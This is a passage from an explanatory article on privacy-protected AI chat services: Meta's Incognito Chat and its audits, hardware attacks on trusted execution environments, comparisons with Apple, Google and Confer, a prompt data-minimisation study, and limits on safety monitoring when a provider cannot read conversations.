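Meta resolved 16 of the 28 findings, partly resolved four and left eight unresolved. Those eight were all of low severity or informational. The audit report marks two of the high-severity findings as only partly resolved, so Trail of Bits is slightly generous when it writes that Meta patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model.

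The audits are good evidence that the basic design can work and that Meta let outsiders look for faults in it. They are weaker evidence about Incognito Chat, which came out almost nine months after the reports. Meta releases a new version of the underlying system about once a week, so the version the auditors tested was replaced long ago. The check on the graphics processors, which do most of the model's calculations, was unfinished during the audit, and Trail of Bits recommended a separate review of it. Matt Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, told WIRED he was confident that the system does what Meta says. Green had advised Meta on Private Processing, so he knows it well but is not fully independent.

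### Attacks on the hardware

The auditors did not attempt physical attacks, which AMD's protections do not fully cover. In October 2025, academic researchers published a physical attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, recorded the encrypted traffic, and recovered secret keys from protected areas on both AMD and Intel machines. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so it is of little use to a remote criminal. It is more realistic for a data center employee, or for a government that can compel the company to let government technicians in.

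Stealing a processor's key can be worse than stealing one server's data, because the thief can use the key to sign false evidence for a fake server. Meta now logs the identities of the processors it has authorized, which should make a key taken from somebody else's machine useless. The log does not protect against keys stolen from Meta's own machines. For those, Hess and colleagues recommended tamper-evident protection and records of who had handled each processor.

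Meta's white paper acknowledges other weak points. The memory on the Nvidia graphics processors is not encrypted, and neither are the links between them when a model needs several. Meta relies on the chips' packaging and the speed of the connections to make eavesdropping impractical. AMD's protections also do not cover some attacks that infer secrets from how a program uses shared parts of the processor.

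Hess and colleagues warned that an eavesdropper could record the encrypted traffic and decrypt it years later with a quantum computer, when exposing a conversation about an affair or an inherited disease could still do harm.

The hardware is still useful. An intruder who defeated Meta's protection would find only the chats passing through at the time, with no archive of earlier ones, although one server handles several users' chats.

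### Apple, Google and Confer

Apple introduced a similar system, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple designs the server processors itself. It photographs the components in detail before sealing each server, and an outside observer monitors the process. These steps address some of the physical risks that Trail of Bits raised about Meta. Apple also committed to publishing the software for every release and gave researchers tools to run it on their own Macs. Apple's users have to trust one company for the phone, the processor and the software, whereas Meta would need AMD's signature and Cloudflare's log entry to falsely pass a phone's checks.

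Google's Private AI Compute followed in November 2025, first for features on its Pixel phones. It runs Gemini models on Google's own processors inside a protected environment. NCC Group also reviewed this system and found that the timing of traffic through the relay could help identify users under some conditions. Google considered the risk low because so many people use the relay at once. At launch, Google gave outsiders less to inspect than Apple had.

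Confer is an independent chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the encrypted messaging app Signal. Users register with a passkey (a login credential protected by a fingerprint, face scan or PIN), from which the app derives its encryption keys. heise online's *Confer* reports that these keys stay on the user's device and that the model runs in a trusted execution environment. The project is open source, and according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal's founder is building a private chatbot*, people with the technical knowledge can check which code the server is running.

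| Service | What remains after the reply | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Incognito Chat | No chat text on the server; WhatsApp can see that the account used the feature; search queries have left the protected area | Signed evidence, Cloudflare's log, and programs released to eligible researchers |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | No request or reply on the server | Signed evidence, a public log, and the software for each release |
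| Google Private AI Compute | No request or reply on the server | At launch, a technical description and NCC Group's review |
| Confer | An encrypted chat history | Signed evidence and open source code |

Confer's approach is the most useful for people who want to return to old chats. The company stores the history, but the key to decrypt it is on users' devices, according to an article quoted in Briefly's *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did*. A thief who copied the database or a lawyer who obtained it with a court order would get encrypted text. But a user who lost every copy of the key would also lose the history, because Confer could not restore it.

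### Copies outside the protected hardware

Incognito Chat protects the woman's conversation while it is on Meta's server. Spyware on her phone could read the text before the phone encrypts it, and a partner who picks up the unlocked phone during a session can read the conversation. She also has to paste the letter into an email to use it, and she might take a screenshot of the advice that came with it. Police could find these copies on her phone, as federal agents did with the Claude documents in the *Heppner* case.

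Memory is harder to reconcile with this design, because a chatbot that recalls last month's conversation needs a record of it. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, told WIRED that the company may develop a way for users to keep some or all of their Incognito chats within Private Processing. Such a history could resemble Confer's if only the user's device holds the key. But if Meta could recover the key for someone who has lost a phone, it could probably also recover it for a court.

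Users also depend on Meta continuing to offer the mode. WIRED notes that in the week Meta launched Incognito Chat, it removed the option of end-to-end encryption from Instagram's direct messages, after years of promising to make it the default there.

### Sealed Mode and the health products

Christakis proposed a similar service in March 2026, two months before Meta's launch, under the name Sealed Mode. A provider would offer a clearly labeled mode for sensitive conversations with six components:

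- no training on the conversations
- no advertising based on them
- personalization kept separate from the user's ordinary chats
- strict retention limits
- as little human review as possible
- "cryptographic hardening", or technical limits on the provider's own access.

Christakis then compared this standard with the five consumer products that connect medical records to a chatbot, and none met all of it. All five companies promised not to train on health data and to keep health chats separate from other chats, but none had technical limits that would stop the company itself from reading the chats. Four of the five described the restrictions on staff access vaguely or not at all. None had published a detailed security design or submitted to independent verification.

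The lack of technical limits is the most serious gap, because without them the provider holds readable conversations that a court can demand. The other protections are also easier to weaken than technical limits. For example, Amazon's promise allows training on "abstracted patterns" without directly identifying information, and a company can change its policy later.

Christakis also objects that the companies tied the protection to connecting medical records. OpenAI says 230 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every week, and most of them have probably not connected any records. Christakis argues that the companies should have offered protected conversations everywhere first and added medical records later where the law allows. Combining the two kept both out of Europe, where the rules on health data and medical devices apply mainly to the records. The criticism is persuasive because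 someone frightened by a new symptom may not have any records to connect yet.

Incognito Chat starts from the conversation, as Christakis recommended, and does well on retention, human review and technical limits. Its rules on training and advertising are less explicit, and TechRepublic notes that Meta's launch announcement gives no separate training policy for these chats. Meta can't train on text it never receives, but it receives the search queries, so a written rule should cover those.

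### Sending less in the first place

Users of any chat service can also protect themselves by leaving details out of their prompts. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) used 533 prompts containing personal information to measure how many details a model did not need. Of these prompts, 315 were open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, and the rest were multiple-choice questions on medicine and law.

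Their software marked each personal detail, which it could keep, make vaguer (so that "New York" becomes "a city in the U.S."), or replace with a placeholder. It tested each detail separately to find which ones the model needed. It then started with the most heavily censored version of the prompt and restored details one step at a time, in an order set by a small model trained to judge which version revealed less. It stopped at the first version that produced an acceptable answer.

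For open-ended requests, an answer counted as "acceptable" if another model, GPT-4o, passed it after comparing it with the answer to the original prompt. The software put the real names back into the answer before this comparison, so a letter written to "[NAME1]" would be addressed to the right person.

| Model answering open-ended requests | Removed | Made vaguer | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% |
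| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% |

The nine models tested ranged from GPT-5 to one small enough to run on a phone. The more capable models generally needed fewer details. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 still answered correctly with 98% of the details removed.

These figures do not show that removing details leaves answers just as good. The test was pass or fail, so a slightly worse answer could still count as equally good. Zhou and colleagues also used only those medical and legal questions that all nine models had already answered correctly five times in a row. Harder questions might depend on details, such as a patient's occupation, that easier ones do not need.

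The removals hid most of the details from a reader of the prompt. When two other models tried to guess the originals, they recovered 3% to 8% of the details that had been removed and 6% to 15% of those made vaguer, depending on the dataset. A determined investigator would do better, because these models saw only the message and could not search the web, unlike the models in Tianshi Li's experiment with redacted interviews.

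The method can't yet protect a real prompt, because it has to send the uncensored original and compare answers to determine which details could have been left out. A practical tool would have to predict those details on the user's own device. When Zhou and colleagues asked the models to make that prediction, the models did poorly, often making a detail vaguer when they could have removed it.

People can still apply the idea by hand. The woman has to request six weeks of medical leave in her letter, but she doesn't need to tell the chatbot her name, her doctor's name or that her manager drinks. She may not need to mention her depression either, unless she wants it in the letter. Leaving these details out would help her even if the provider kept the chat for years or an intruder read it as it arrived. It helps much less when the question itself is sensitive. Someone who asks how to tell their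 wife about an affair can leave out every name but still has to mention the affair.

### When the provider cannot step in

A provider that can't read conversations also can't have staff review a threat and decide whether to call the police, as OpenAI's staff did before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Christakis says this reopens the debate about encryption in a setting that is new because the provider's own model takes part in the conversation. The model might, for instance, give an unstable user bad advice.

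Software can still check a conversation inside the protected hardware. In Private Processing, some models can classify what users write, and Meta says the system hides even the amount of traffic to those models so that Meta cannot infer the results. The audited version also had a model called Output Guard. Cathcart told Good Morning America that when users raise harmful topics, Incognito Chat steers them toward helpful information, then refuses to answer, and eventually stops responding.

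Meta's software can show a helpline number to a person in a suicidal crisis as quickly as an ordinary chatbot can, because this requires no human reviewer. Mistakes are also less dangerous, because if the software misreads a frightened father's question about intrusive thoughts, he may not get an answer, but nobody sends the police to his home. But Meta cannot examine the conversations its software misjudged, so it has to improve the software with invented or volunteered examples. Each session also starts afresh, so a person planning an attack can close the app after a refusal and try again with no record of it.

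Meta could program the protected software to send an alert. Researchers might notice this in the published programs, so it would be hard to do secretly. An alert without the conversation's text would be a poor basis for action, because most of the people flagged would probably be harmless and no reviewer could read their conversations to clear them. If the software released the text as well, Meta could no longer say that nobody else can read the chats. Meta would also have to link the alert to a person, which the anonymous credential and the relay are meant to prevent.

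Checks on the phone itself have an advantage because the phone already has the text and its owner's location. It could display the nearest emergency service, or offer to call a friend, without sending Meta any information. Having the phone report its owner raises other problems. In 2021 Apple proposed having iPhones check photos for known child abuse images before uploading them, but it abandoned the plan after critics warned that governments would demand checks for other material. A list of forbidden subjects in private conversations would be even easier to extend. Dangerous users could also avoid the check by using a modified app or another chatbot.

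Tracing misuse is difficult for the same reasons. The limited-use credentials let Meta restrict how often someone uses the service, which should slow repeated attempts at a forbidden prompt. But Meta cannot link those attempts or study them afterwards, the same problem that led Anthropic to withdraw zero data retention for its strongest models. This matters less for a text-only assistant in a messaging app than for a model that can break into computer systems.

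Reports from users avoid most of these problems because the sender chooses to reveal the conversation. WhatsApp lets people export a record of their Private Processing requests, including the text and signed evidence of which software handled it. A parent might use this record to show that the assistant had encouraged a child to self-harm. But the feature is off by default, and it may not cover Incognito Chat, since the only request types Meta lists for it are summaries and writing suggestions. The export also redacts messages that are no longer available. If the child's chat had disappeared when the phone locked, the parent would probably have nothing to export, and neither the family nor Meta could prove what the assistant had said.
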